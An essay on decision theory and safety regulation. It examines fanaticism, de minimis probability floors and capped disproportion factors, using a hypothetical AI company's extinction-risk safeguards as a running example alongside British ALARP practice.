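Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* accepts that some arguments for fanaticism damage certain moderate theories, but says that more plausible moderate theories escape them. The remaining arguments raise difficulties for moderates in general, but fanatics share those difficulties, so Barrett sees little reason to give up the common-sense view that fanaticism is wrong. He compares the situation to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects at ordinary speeds but fails for extremely small masses and extremely high speeds. Multiplying probability by value might similarly work for chemical plants and fail at probabilities like 10⁻¹⁵. The comparison makes moderation easier to believe, but physicists also have theories that give the right answers where classical mechanics fails, and a regulator would need an equivalent for tiny probabilities.

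### Each person's chances

Tarsney finds another argument for fanaticism more compelling than the spectrum argument. The other argument starts from Anteriority, the principle that two options are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life.

Suppose two options affect 1,000 groups of a million possible people each. In the first, one random group comes to exist, and everyone in it is miserable. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the groups exist in misery, and otherwise none of them exist. Each possible person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a miserable life in both options, so by Anteriority the options are equally bad. The first option makes a million miserable lives certain. If avoiding that is worth some sacrifice, then avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion miserable lives is worth the same sacrifice. With more groups, the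 probability can be arbitrarily small.

The argument needs three other assumptions. The first is transitivity, and the second is that adding enough miserable lives can make any outcome worse than any other. The third is a rule that Tarsney calls Superdominance, under which one option is better than another if its worst possible result is better than the other's best.

HSE's policy on large accidents conflicts with Anteriority. If one accident that kills ten people is worse than ten accidents that kill one each, two arrangements can differ in value even when every worker faces the same risk in both. But following this policy would hardly make a regulator less fanatical, because it gives more weight to rare, large losses.

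The assumptions contradict each other when there are infinitely many possible results. Suppose someone again tosses a coin until it lands tails. One group of possible people live well if tails comes up on the first toss and badly if it comes up later, with a ½ chance of each. A second group exist only if the first toss is heads. They live well if tails comes up on the second toss and badly if it comes up later, with a ¼ chance of each. Further groups follow the same pattern, and each is large enough to outweigh all earlier groups combined. The result is always better than if none of these people had existed. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the result always worse. Superdominance therefore implies that the first arrangement is better, but each person's chances are the same in both, so Anteriority implies that the two are equally good.

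A fanatic could apply Anteriority only to finite cases. Tarsney would rather reject Anteriority, partly because of an example about extinction. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft. The first will work only if a certain theory is true, and that theory implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations. The second will work only if a rival theory is true, and that one implies that humanity is almost certainly alone. The two theories are equally likely, and each person's chances are the same with either craft. Even so, it seems reasonable to prefer the second, because it greatly reduces the chance of a universe with no intelligent life. Anyone who agrees cares about how the world as a whole turns out, as well as about each person's chances.

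Jeffrey Russell found a similar conflict. Plausible general principles count against fanaticism, but restricted versions of them, combined with stronger assumptions, support it. Russell concluded that every consistent view is very strange.

### A thousand relaxed rules

A theory can reject fanaticism about choices like measure 4, where a remote danger is the only danger, and still require the company to pay any price for measure 1, which slightly lowers a much larger probability. Tarsney therefore defines a general form of anti-fanaticism that covers both cases. It says that there is a sure loss so large, and a change in probability so small, that a person should never accept the loss to avoid the change, whatever the outcomes are and however likely they were to begin with.

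His main result is that this general form leads to circular preferences. Suppose a regulator ignores any change in probability of 1 in 1,000 or less, and is deciding whether to relax 1,000 safety rules. One of 1,000 tickets will be drawn at random, and each rule is matched to a different ticket. Relaxing a rule is certain to make the world one unit better, but if that rule's ticket is drawn, it also causes a disaster that makes the world 1,001 units worse. The regulator approves the first relaxation because it brings a certain benefit and adds only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, then approves the other 999 for the same reason. One disaster is now certain, and the world will be one unit worse than if every rule had stayed in place. The regulator prefers each new position to the last, but also prefers the original position to the final one.

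Besides the ban on circular preferences, the proof assumes only that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse outcome for certain, and that every outcome could be worse (or, in the version about gains, better). These assumptions are weaker than those behind the arguments for fanaticism. However, Tarsney admits that the circles may be very long. A regulator who ignored only changes smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ would have to make at least 10¹⁵ decisions to complete a circle, which will never happen. To excuse the company from measure 1, the regulator would have to ignore changes as large as 10⁻⁸, and a hundred million decisions might then be enough.

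Tarsney concludes that full fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism are both irrational, but that a range of attitudes between them is rationally permissible. A rational person may, for example, put an upper limit on the utility of outcomes, or have no settled preference between a safe option and a gamble. Someone with no settled preference can avoid choosing in a circle by treating each choice as a commitment. The regulator could approve the first 999 relaxations and refuse the last, because approving it would leave things worse than at the start.

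Regulators could do something similar by following their own precedents. But permissivism is a theory of what one person may rationally prefer, and a regulator must also justify its decisions to the companies that pay for them. If requiring measure 4 and waiving it are both rational, the company can ask why it should have to pay £1bn for it.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In practice the rival theories may disagree less often than these examples suggest. Tarsney argues for this using stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Fanatics, permissivists and many anti-fanatics can all accept this principle.

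Tarsney combines stochastic dominance with background uncertainty, our ignorance of how much value exists in the parts of the world that a decision does not affect. We know little about how many animals have ever lived or whether their lives were good, and even less about life elsewhere in the universe. Tarsney proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another, enough background uncertainty will make the first option stochastically dominant. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must then choose that option, whatever they think about small probabilities.

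But for any given amount of background uncertainty, this result does not hold when the probabilities are small enough. Suppose the choice is between saving some lives for certain and taking a small chance of securing an astronomically valuable future. Under Tarsney's assumptions, the gamble dominates only if its probability is greater than roughly the number of lives saved divided by the interquartile range of the background uncertainty (the gap between its 25th and 75th percentiles).

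Suppose the spread is equivalent to a trillion human lives, and the company could instead use its money to save lives at £2m each.

| Measure | Lives the money could save | Probability needed | Δp | Does the measure dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 2 | 400 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 3 | 16,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes, narrowly |
| 4 | 500 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ | No |

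On these figures, even an opponent of fanaticism would have to prefer each of the first three measures to saving lives in the ordinary way, but could refuse measure 4 no matter how many future lives were at stake. Many people would want a theory to give roughly this result. Tarsney similarly thinks that reducing extinction risk probably passes the test when the alternative is an ordinary charity, but that nobody has to wear full protective equipment to work every day because they might be carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity.

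The result depends heavily on the spread. If the spread were only a billion lives, the probability needed for measure 1 would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, and none of the four measures would dominate. Tarsney also assumes that all lives count equally wherever they are, and that their values add up. A British regulator, who values preventing deaths among workers and the public, has no obvious reason to consider past fish or distant aliens.

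Background uncertainty also helps to explain another of Wilkinson's costs, that opponents of fanaticism must sometimes rank options differently from how they know they would if they learned more. Suppose someone ignores small probabilities except to break ties. If she knew exactly how much value the rest of the universe contained, she would save 20 lives for certain rather than take a 10⁻⁸ chance of securing a vast future, whatever that amount was. But while she is uncertain about the amount, the gamble may dominate, in which case she must take it.

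### Where a regulator can stop

Making the company pay £1bn to remove the remote pathway seems absurd, but every way of avoiding that requirement also has consequences that seem absurd. The regulator therefore cannot reject an unlimited factor merely because requiring measure 4 seems absurd. To waive measure 4 however large the loss might be, the regulator must either reject one of the steps from the explosion to the remote pathway or accept every step and reject the conclusion. Rejecting a step is timid, whether on the grounds that the probability has become too small to count or that losses cannot get any worse. Accepting every step but rejecting the conclusion means giving up transitivity.

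None of this helps a defender of lexical priority, who also has to reject a step in the spectrum argument. If avoiding extinction takes priority over everything else, a danger that is 1% less likely to cause extinction is always less serious, whatever else it would destroy. Lexical priority therefore has the drawbacks of both fanaticism and timidity. The spectrum argument supports only an unbounded valuation, in which a less likely catastrophe must be larger to justify the same sacrifice.

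Some of these consequences are easier for a regulator to accept than for an ideally rational person. Regulators already draw sharp lines between levels of risk, and no agency will make a quadrillion decisions in a row. A ruling that depended on distant history would be much harder to defend. For example, a company could reasonably appeal if it had to spend £1bn because the ancient Egyptians turned out to have been happier than historians thought.

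## Ignoring probabilities below a floor

A regulator that already draws sharp lines between levels of risk could draw one more and ignore every probability below it. The company would then not have to spend anything on measure 4, however many future lives someone claimed were at stake, because a larger loss does not make the remote pathway more probable.

Risk managers call this a *de minimis* rule. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) traces the term to a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. American agencies have often declined to regulate a chemical that gives a person less than a one in a million lifetime chance of cancer. Flood planners often prepare only for floods up to the size they expect once in a hundred years. *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* (Mumpower 1986) describes the purpose as avoiding wasted effort on trivial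 risks.

The idea dates back at least to 1777, when the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. Buffon wanted to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg lottery, where the largest prizes hardly ever come up. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, held that each lottery has its own floor above zero, and that a rational person need not consider outcomes less likely than that. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, lets people choose their own floor within reason, and puts his at about one in two quadrillion. Kosonen, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, uses the name "probability discounting" for the general view that we should ignore tiny probabilities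 in practical decisions.

Buffon's floor is about 200 billion times as high as Monton's. It would let a regulator ignore an extinction risk with an expected loss of almost 800,000 people. Monton's floor would not even excuse the company from measure 4, since the remote pathway's probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is twice that floor.

### Small risks and small changes in risk

Under a threshold floor, decision-makers ignore a catastrophe if its probability is below a set level. Under a difference floor, they ignore a safeguard if its Δp is below a set level, however probable the catastrophe is.

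Suppose D is infinite and the regulator tries first a threshold floor of 10⁻¹², then a difference floor of 10⁻⁷. According to Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), the philosopher Martin Peterson thought nobody would doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² was negligible.

| Measure | Probability of the pathway | Δp | Threshold floor at 10⁻¹² | Difference floor at 10⁻⁷ |
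|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger protection of model weights | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | Compulsory at any price | Ignored |
| 2. Longer testing before release | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | Compulsory at any price | Ignored |
| 3. Withdrawal of a product line | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Compulsory at any price | Ignored |
| 4. Removal of a remote pathway | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | Ignored | Ignored |

The threshold floor saves the company £1bn, but the company must still pay £32.84bn for the other three measures. It would have to adopt measure 3 even if withdrawing the product line cost £32 trillion, because the floor only excludes dangers that are too improbable and doesn't limit spending to prevent the others. The duty would end if the probability of the recognised pathway fell below 10⁻¹², a billionth of its present level. But the endless testing programme described earlier would lower that probability by only 2 × 10⁻⁸ in total,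 so the company would still have to test for ever.

Under the difference floor, the company doesn't have to take any of the measures. It can refuse measure 1, which costs £40m and is worth £160m, and do nothing about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. The regulator could lower the difference floor to 10⁻⁹, which would make the first three measures compulsory but not the fourth. But no difference floor can require measure 1 without also requiring measure 2, since they have the same Δp and differ only in cost. A floor high enough to excuse the company from measure 3, which costs £32bn, would also excuse it from the two cheaper measures.

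Ignoring probabilities below a floor probably won't eliminate concern about extinction. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in deciding what to do. If AI researchers' estimates are even roughly right, the total risk from AI is far above any floor that philosophers have proposed.

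### The splitting problem

Suppose the regulator sets a difference floor at 10⁻¹², which measure 1 clears easily. The company then divides the work into 100,000 steps, such as encrypting one server or vetting one contractor. Each step costs £400 and lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹³, so each falls below the floor and the company may refuse them one by one. Yet

100,000 × 10⁻¹³ = 10⁻⁸,

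which is the whole of measure 1.

This can happen without anyone cheating. In the testing programme, each month's reduction in risk is half the previous month's. With a difference floor of 10⁻¹², a company that counts in months may stop after 14 months, having spent £11.2bn. If it counts in days instead, with each month's reduction spread evenly over thirty days, it may stop after nine months, having spent £7.2bn, which is £4bn less.

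With a threshold floor, the company can split the danger instead of the safeguard. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) repeats Martin Smith's example of a house with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, divided equally between two types. If the floor is 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type but not asbestos as a whole. Similarly, the company could describe its recognised pathway in enough detail to divide it into ten billion pathways, each with a probability of 10⁻¹³, and ignore them all.

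The regulator could fix this by adding up the probabilities of all routes to extinction before applying the floor, which is reasonable because they all lead to the same outcome. But the sum then includes the remote pathway. The total is 0.001 plus 10⁻¹⁵, which is far above the floor, and measure 4 lowers it, so an infinite factor makes measure 4 compulsory again. The threshold floor therefore excuses the company from measure 4 only if the regulator counts pathways separately, and in that case the company can escape its other duties by dividing the danger into pathways that each fall below the floor.

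A regulator could forbid artificial splitting, as environmental law does when a developer divides a large project to avoid an assessment. It would still need a principle for deciding whether dangers count as one or several. Mumpower warned that the level of risk a *de minimis* rule allows in practice could differ greatly from the official one. For example, a town's drinking water may contain hundreds of chemicals, each just below the cutoff.

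Martin Smith proposes a floor that people cannot get around by splitting a risk into smaller ones. He would let people ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need special explanation if they happened. Losing a hand of poker needs no special explanation, but a bus taking an hour over a twenty-minute journey does, such as a breakdown or roadworks. Abnormality does not add up as probability does. Finding one type of asbestos or the other in the house is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so it makes no difference whether the owner considers them together or separately.

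Lundgren and Stefánsson object that abnormal outcomes can be both probable and severe. Radon gas is normal in some areas, but the most dangerous concentrations are extreme ones, which would be abnormal even there. Extinction from AI would certainly need a special explanation, so a floor of this kind might let the company ignore the recognised pathway, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Peterson's theorems

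Peterson gave reasons to think that splitting is more than a practical problem that careful drafting might fix. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he proved two theorems about rules that put avoiding catastrophe first.

The first theorem concerns a rule without a floor. The rule prefers whichever act is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and treats two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to cause one. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that this contradicts the idea that, other things being equal, an act is better if it makes a bad outcome less likely. If two acts carry the same chance of extinction but one is more likely to waste £1bn, the rule still treats them as equally good. The theorem does not apply to lexical priority because lexical priority uses lesser goods to break ties.

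The second theorem concerns a rule with floors. It ranks one act above another if the first is less likely to cause a catastrophe, provided that the two catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson proved that this rule cannot hold together with all three of these conditions. First, preferences must be complete and transitive. Second, an act that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens must not rank below it. Third, Peterson's Archimedean condition requires that a change in the likelihood of a catastrophe can exactly offset a change in the likelihood of ordinary outcomes.

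Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends precaution, accepts that his version of the precautionary principle implies Peterson's rule, but he rejects the Archimedean condition. Someone facing a new danger may be able to sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and the evidence for them into a few rough grades. Steel doubts that this person could say non-arbitrarily how much more credible a catastrophe would have to become to exactly offset a given improvement.

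### Why a difference floor violates transitivity

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, rebuilds the second theorem without the exact offset and without the condition about acts that turn out at least as well whatever happens. His first impossibility result is that no decision rule can satisfy all of the following:

- **The difference-floor rule.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely, the safer act is better.
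- **Weak Archimedes.** Some increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe can be at least made up for by raising the likelihood of one ordinary outcome relative to a worse one.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

He also assumes that unless a catastrophe is already almost certain, its likelihood can be raised by enough to count under the rule. None of this requires numerical probabilities, only that the decision-maker can compare some likelihoods.

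Suppose the regulator uses an infinite factor with a difference floor of 10⁻⁷, and the company asks to relax its precautions one at a time. Each relaxation saves £1m and raises the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸. The regulator ignores this increase because it is below the floor, and so considers each new position at least as good as the one before. By transitivity, the position after eleven relaxations is at least as good as the original. But the probability has then risen by 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the floor, so the regulator must also consider the original better, however much money the relaxations saved.

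The circle has the same cause as the one in Tarsney's example of a thousand relaxed rules, but it takes only eleven steps and doesn't require the world to end up facing certain disaster.

A regulator could break the circle by measuring every change from a fixed starting point and refusing the eleventh request. This is sensible for a licensing office, but it makes the result depend on the order of the requests. The company would have to keep whichever precaution it asked to relax last, even if it was the most expensive. The regulator would also need a reason to start the count on one date rather than another, since resetting it every year would allow ten more relaxations each time.

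### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, makes three objections to Peterson's second theorem, which bear on Stefánsson's version too.

The most important objection to the Archimedean condition is that it begs the question. People who believe in precaution think catastrophes are so bad that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for them. If they are right, nothing can offset an increase in the chance of catastrophe. A rule that expresses this belief will naturally contradict a condition that denies it.

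Stefánsson answers that we can sometimes compare two goods even if they have no exact rate of exchange. A very pleasant life with slightly less freedom may be better than a dull life with slightly more, even if no amount of pleasure exactly equals any amount of freedom. He admits that this will not persuade someone who rejects every trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary goods, but he finds that view too implausible to discuss at length.

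A supporter of lexical priority holds that view, so she could dismiss both results if she had no floor. But the purpose of a floor is to allow such trade-offs. Once the regulator ignores changes smaller than 10⁻⁷, any saving can justify a change of 10⁻⁸, and accepting this is all of Weak Archimedes that the example with eleven relaxations requires. Boyer-Kassem's objection therefore protects the unlimited factor only in its original form, which has no floor and makes measure 4 compulsory.

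Another objection is that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely way for each act to cause a catastrophe. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a nuclear power station is leaking and a repair team can use method X or method Y. Suppose X could kill the team in five ways, with a probability of 2% each, and Y could kill it in one way, with a probability of 3%. The rule compares 2% with 3% and may recommend X, although X is more than three times as dangerous overall. If someone counts the five ways as one, the rule recommends Y.

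Stefánsson replies that decision theorists normally merge possibilities that lead to the same results, and that the rule was meant only for cases with a single possible catastrophe. This is enough for his purpose, because a general principle that leads to bad choices in simple cases is a bad principle. The reply works well for extinction, which is easy to treat as a single outcome. But the regulator must then merge the remote pathway with the recognised one, so a threshold floor no longer exempts the company from measure 4.

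Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that precaution matters most when nobody can list the possible outcomes, as when manufacturers first used the chemicals that later damaged the ozone layer. Stefánsson concedes that his results do not cover such cases, but says that nobody has yet stated a plausible and precise decision rule for them. Stewart generalises the theorems further than either of them, showing that similar contradictions arise even when some likelihoods and some values cannot be compared, so appealing to deep uncertainty or incommensurable values is not enough to restore consistency.

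### Why a threshold floor prevents case-by-case decisions

A threshold floor can satisfy transitivity, because it gives each option a fixed place on one side of the line. Stefánsson's second result is that it conflicts with a different principle. The conditions are:

- **The threshold-floor rule.** If one act makes a catastrophe more likely than the threshold and another does not, and the catastrophes are equally bad, the second act is better.
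- **Weak Archimedes, restricted.** The trade-offs described above remain possible, except when the likelihood of the catastrophe is already exactly at the threshold.
- **Sub-alternative Dominance.** If two plans divide into matching parts, and each part of the second plan is at least as good as the matching part of the first, then the second plan is at least as good as the first.

The restriction is necessary because once the likelihood of catastrophe is at the threshold, the rule forbids any further increase, whatever the benefit. Stefánsson again assumes that this likelihood can rise far enough to matter, here by crossing the threshold.

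Sub-alternative Dominance is not always reasonable. Someone might prefer a few drinks to none on each evening of the year, considered on its own, and still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. Stefánsson therefore applies the principle only where the parts of a plan do not interact, meaning that the relative likelihood and desirability of the outcomes in each part are the same whether or not the rest of the plan goes ahead. In his example, someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season should prefer Boston for the year.

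Suppose the company runs two independent data centres and the floor is 10⁻¹². Under the cautious plan, each centre has a 4 × 10⁻¹³ chance of causing extinction. Under the ambitious plan, each has a 6 × 10⁻¹³ chance and earns £10m more.

| | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan | Better option under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First centre | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | Ambitious |
| Second centre | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | Ambitious |
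| Both together | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | Cautious |

Both risks at each centre are below the floor, so the regulator ignores them and decides on the extra £10m alone. But the combined risk from the two ambitious centres exceeds the floor, while the combined risk from the two cautious ones does not. With an infinite factor, the regulator must forbid the two ambitious centres together, whatever the cost, although it would approve each one separately.

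Stefánsson thinks that a regulator might accept the logic of this but not its administrative consequences. A regulator that approves farm chemicals one by one could end up allowing a total risk that its own rule forbids. To avoid this, it would have to consider together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval. A difference floor has the same defect and also violates transitivity.

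Lundgren and Stefánsson turn the point into a dilemma for *de minimis* rules. If each locality applies the rule to its own small risk, the localities may together accept risks that are almost certain to kill someone somewhere. If a central body applies the rule to the whole population over time, it needs to know about decisions that nobody has made yet. Applying the rule properly would therefore take more effort than anyone could manage, which defeats its purpose of saving effort.

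The risk researchers Terje Aven and Azadeh Seif have defended the rule as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). The best practical defence is probably that a risk budget can set the floor. The regulator could allow AI systems a total extinction risk of 10⁻¹², forecast that companies will build 1,000 systems, and give each system a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. But the company's remote pathway has exactly that probability. The company could ignore the pathway if the forecast were 900 systems, because each floor would be slightly higher, but would have to pay £1bn to remove it if the forecast were 1,100.

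Steel told Stefánsson that he takes the results to show which ordinary principles a defender of precaution must reject. This position is consistent, but a regulator that adopted it would have to explain to companies why its rankings are circular, or why it rejected a plan after approving every part of it.

### Free safeguards and cancelled contracts

A floor causes problems even in a single decision. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of giving cancer to a child with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores that chance completely, it must judge the paints equally good, even though the other paint is at least as safe whatever happens and safer if such a child comes to play. Similarly, a regulator who ignored the remote pathway would have no reason to want the company to adopt measure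 4, even if it cost nothing.

The natural reply is to use the ignored risks to break ties, so that the committee buys the safer paint. Lundgren and Stefánsson accept that their objection affects only rules that ignore small risks completely. But tie-breaking helps only when the options are otherwise equal. If the safer paint cost a penny more, the committee would have to buy the other.

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection to Nicholas Smith's proposal. He argued that anyone who ignores small probabilities must either violate dominance reasoning of this kind or be willing to take any amount of risk for any reward, however small. In his reply, Smith questioned whether the infinite decisions involved are legitimate and denied that the implication is unacceptable. His first point has some force against a paradox about infinitely many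 choices, but less against the company's 100,000 steps, which are finite and could all appear in one year's budget.

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can be led to pay for nothing. Suppose the company has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a licence for a new site. The site would have a 10⁻¹¹ chance of causing extinction unless the company installed a £1m safeguard, and the threshold floor is 10⁻¹². The company already has a contract for the safeguard, with payment due only if it gets the licence. At present the overall chance of extinction from the site is

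1/100 × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻¹³,

which is below the floor. The contract therefore looks like a cost without a benefit, and the company pays £100 to cancel it. If the licence then arrives, the probability is 10⁻¹¹, which is above the floor, and an infinite factor obliges the company to buy the safeguard again. It has lost at least £100 whatever happens.

A company that looked ahead would foresee this and keep the contract. But a company with no contract yet would know that it will buy the safeguard if the licence arrives, and would for now regard that purchase as a waste. It would therefore pay now for a binding promise never to buy the safeguard, even though it could avoid the expense for free by not buying it later. Kosonen thinks money pumps of this sort undermine the case for ignoring small probabilities. A regulator could prevent them by requiring companies to make one plan at the start and keep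 to it, but this would forbid a safeguard on a site where the danger was above the floor.

Ignoring small probabilities is also called Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it before Buffon did. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) considers lotteries in which every outcome is so improbable that a simple floor would ignore them all. A discounter therefore needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those the floor was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

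Both occur in the company's example. If the regulator adds together the probabilities of all routes to extinction, the total is above the floor, and an infinite factor requires paying any price for any further reduction, even one of 10⁻¹⁵. If the regulator also ignores small reductions, its choices form a cycle after eleven relaxations.

### Where a floor could come from

Even if a floor caused none of these problems, its level would need a justification. Lundgren and Stefánsson review several justifications that Peterson considered.

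One proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. The natural level of a risk is a poor guide to what people should accept, as radon shows, and for extinction this floor would be very permissive. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, inferred from how long humans have survived that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. A floor at that level would allow people to ignore a risk of up to 92,000 expected deaths a year.

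Another proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had materialised. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, showed why this fails for ordinary hazards. Three substances might each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point, from almost zero, 1% and 10% respectively. Investigators could identify the victims of the first but could not distinguish the effect of the third from chance, even though both add the same risk. The proposal fails completely for extinction, because nobody would survive to investigate and every extinction risk would therefore count as negligible.

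A regulator could set the floor at a specific probability. Peterson rejected this as arbitrary, because a risk of 1.00001 in a million is not different in kind from a risk of 1 in a million. He preferred a vague limit, with some risks clearly above it and others clearly below. A vague limit matches the way people talk about small risks, but a company deciding whether to spend £1bn needs to know which side of the limit its risk falls on. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that even a probability of 10⁻¹² would not be negligible if the population were 10²⁰, since it would then mean 100 million expected deaths. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, objects to the whole approach because it ignores the benefits of the technology that causes the risk and does not consult the people exposed.

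*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets a limit for Britain that resembles a floor. It treats an individual's risk of death of one in a million a year as the upper edge of the "broadly acceptable" band. Among 10,000 people living near a factory, that risk means one expected death every hundred years, but the same probability of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people. At £2m per death prevented, removing the extinction risk would be worth £16bn a year without any disproportion factor.

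*De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* therefore recommends that regulators consider the risk to the population as well as to the individual when they set such levels. Kosonen similarly notes in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that ignoring small probabilities for individuals can differ from ignoring them for populations. HSE's band is not a true floor, because employers must still take reasonably practicable measures against risks within it, so an infinite factor would apply there too.

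The best-known precedent for a limit on the probability of extinction itself is the three in a million that Rendall cites for Compton and the atomic bomb. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, the director of part of the wartime project. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above three in a million, but it was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later wrote that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. A 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller supports Bethe's description of the method, since it compares the energy a reaction would produce with the energy it would lose and gives safety margins instead of probabilities.

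If Buck was right, Compton accepted up to about 7,000 expected deaths at the population of the time, but he did so in a war against an enemy that he feared might build the bomb first. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish accepting a risk after weighing it from leaving it out of the deliberation, and Compton's limit is an example of the first. It was the risk he would take for a particular purpose, so a company with a commercial purpose could not simply adopt it.

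It would still be odd to combine an unlimited factor with a floor of three in a million. At the company's valuation of extinction, that floor would let it ignore expected losses of up to £48bn. A company that put its total extinction risk at 2.9 in a million could refuse a £1 safeguard, while one that put it at 3.1 in a million would have to pay any price to reduce it.

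## Capping the disproportion factor

If a floor is combined with an unlimited factor, a company has to spend nothing on a risk just below the floor but could have to spend any amount on a risk just above it. Capping the factor avoids this jump. With a maximum factor of 10 and no floor, a company with a total extinction risk of 2.9 in a million would have to pay up to £464bn to eliminate it, and a company at 3.1 in a million up to £496bn. A cap would also fit British practice, since regulators there use small factors.

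### The factors regulators use

The best-known figures come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and about 10 for higher risks to the public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still gives inspectors these figures in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which it revised in October 2025.

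HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely even for its example of an explosion that kills 20 people. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline operators that have not set their own. In *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, a talk to the same operators, HSE inspector Rushton (2006) said the factor is "rarely" more than about 30. One of his slides showed a company going from "good business" to "going out of business" as the factor rises.

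None of these figures is a legal maximum, so a regulator that wanted a cap would have to create one. HSE's inspectors apply a factor of at least 10 to almost intolerable risks. HSE has no algorithm for setting the factor, and the courts have given it no authoritative guidance on what to take into account.

The law may soon favour lower factors. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up to speed up nuclear projects, found in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the factor in practice is 10 where a nuclear risk is barely tolerable and 1 where it is broadly acceptable. The Taskforce called Britain an outlier for using gross disproportion at all and proposed legislation to replace it with a test of whether a measure is proportionate. The test would consider, among other things, how many people the hazard could foreseeably affect and whether the measure might prevent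 a desirable activity.

In March 2026, ministers announced in the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* that they were implementing the review's recommendations. They expect to finish by the end of 2027 if Parliament's timetable allows, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

### What the factor is for

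One reason to set the factor above 1 is to bias the decision towards safety. The company pays for the safeguard, while its workers and neighbours bear much of the risk, so it has a motive to overstate the cost. If companies typically claimed twice the true cost, a factor of 2 would correct for the overstatement. Even a regulator who suspected much greater overstatement would need only a larger factor, not an infinite one.

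Uncertainty is a better reason for a high factor. HSE warns its inspectors that a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from a ratio of 1 once they allow for errors. Suppose the company's central estimate of Δp for measure 3 is 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the true figure is equally likely to be a tenth of that, the same, or ten times as much. The average is 3.7 times the central estimate, so a factor of 3.7 would correct for the uncertainty. If the possible errors were hundredfold instead of tenfold, the factor would be about 34.

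This correction has a limit, because no safeguard can remove more risk than there is. Even if measure 3 eliminated the whole recognised pathway, Δp would be only 50,000 times the company's estimate. If the company already uses the average in its calculation, it needs no extra factor for errors in Δp.

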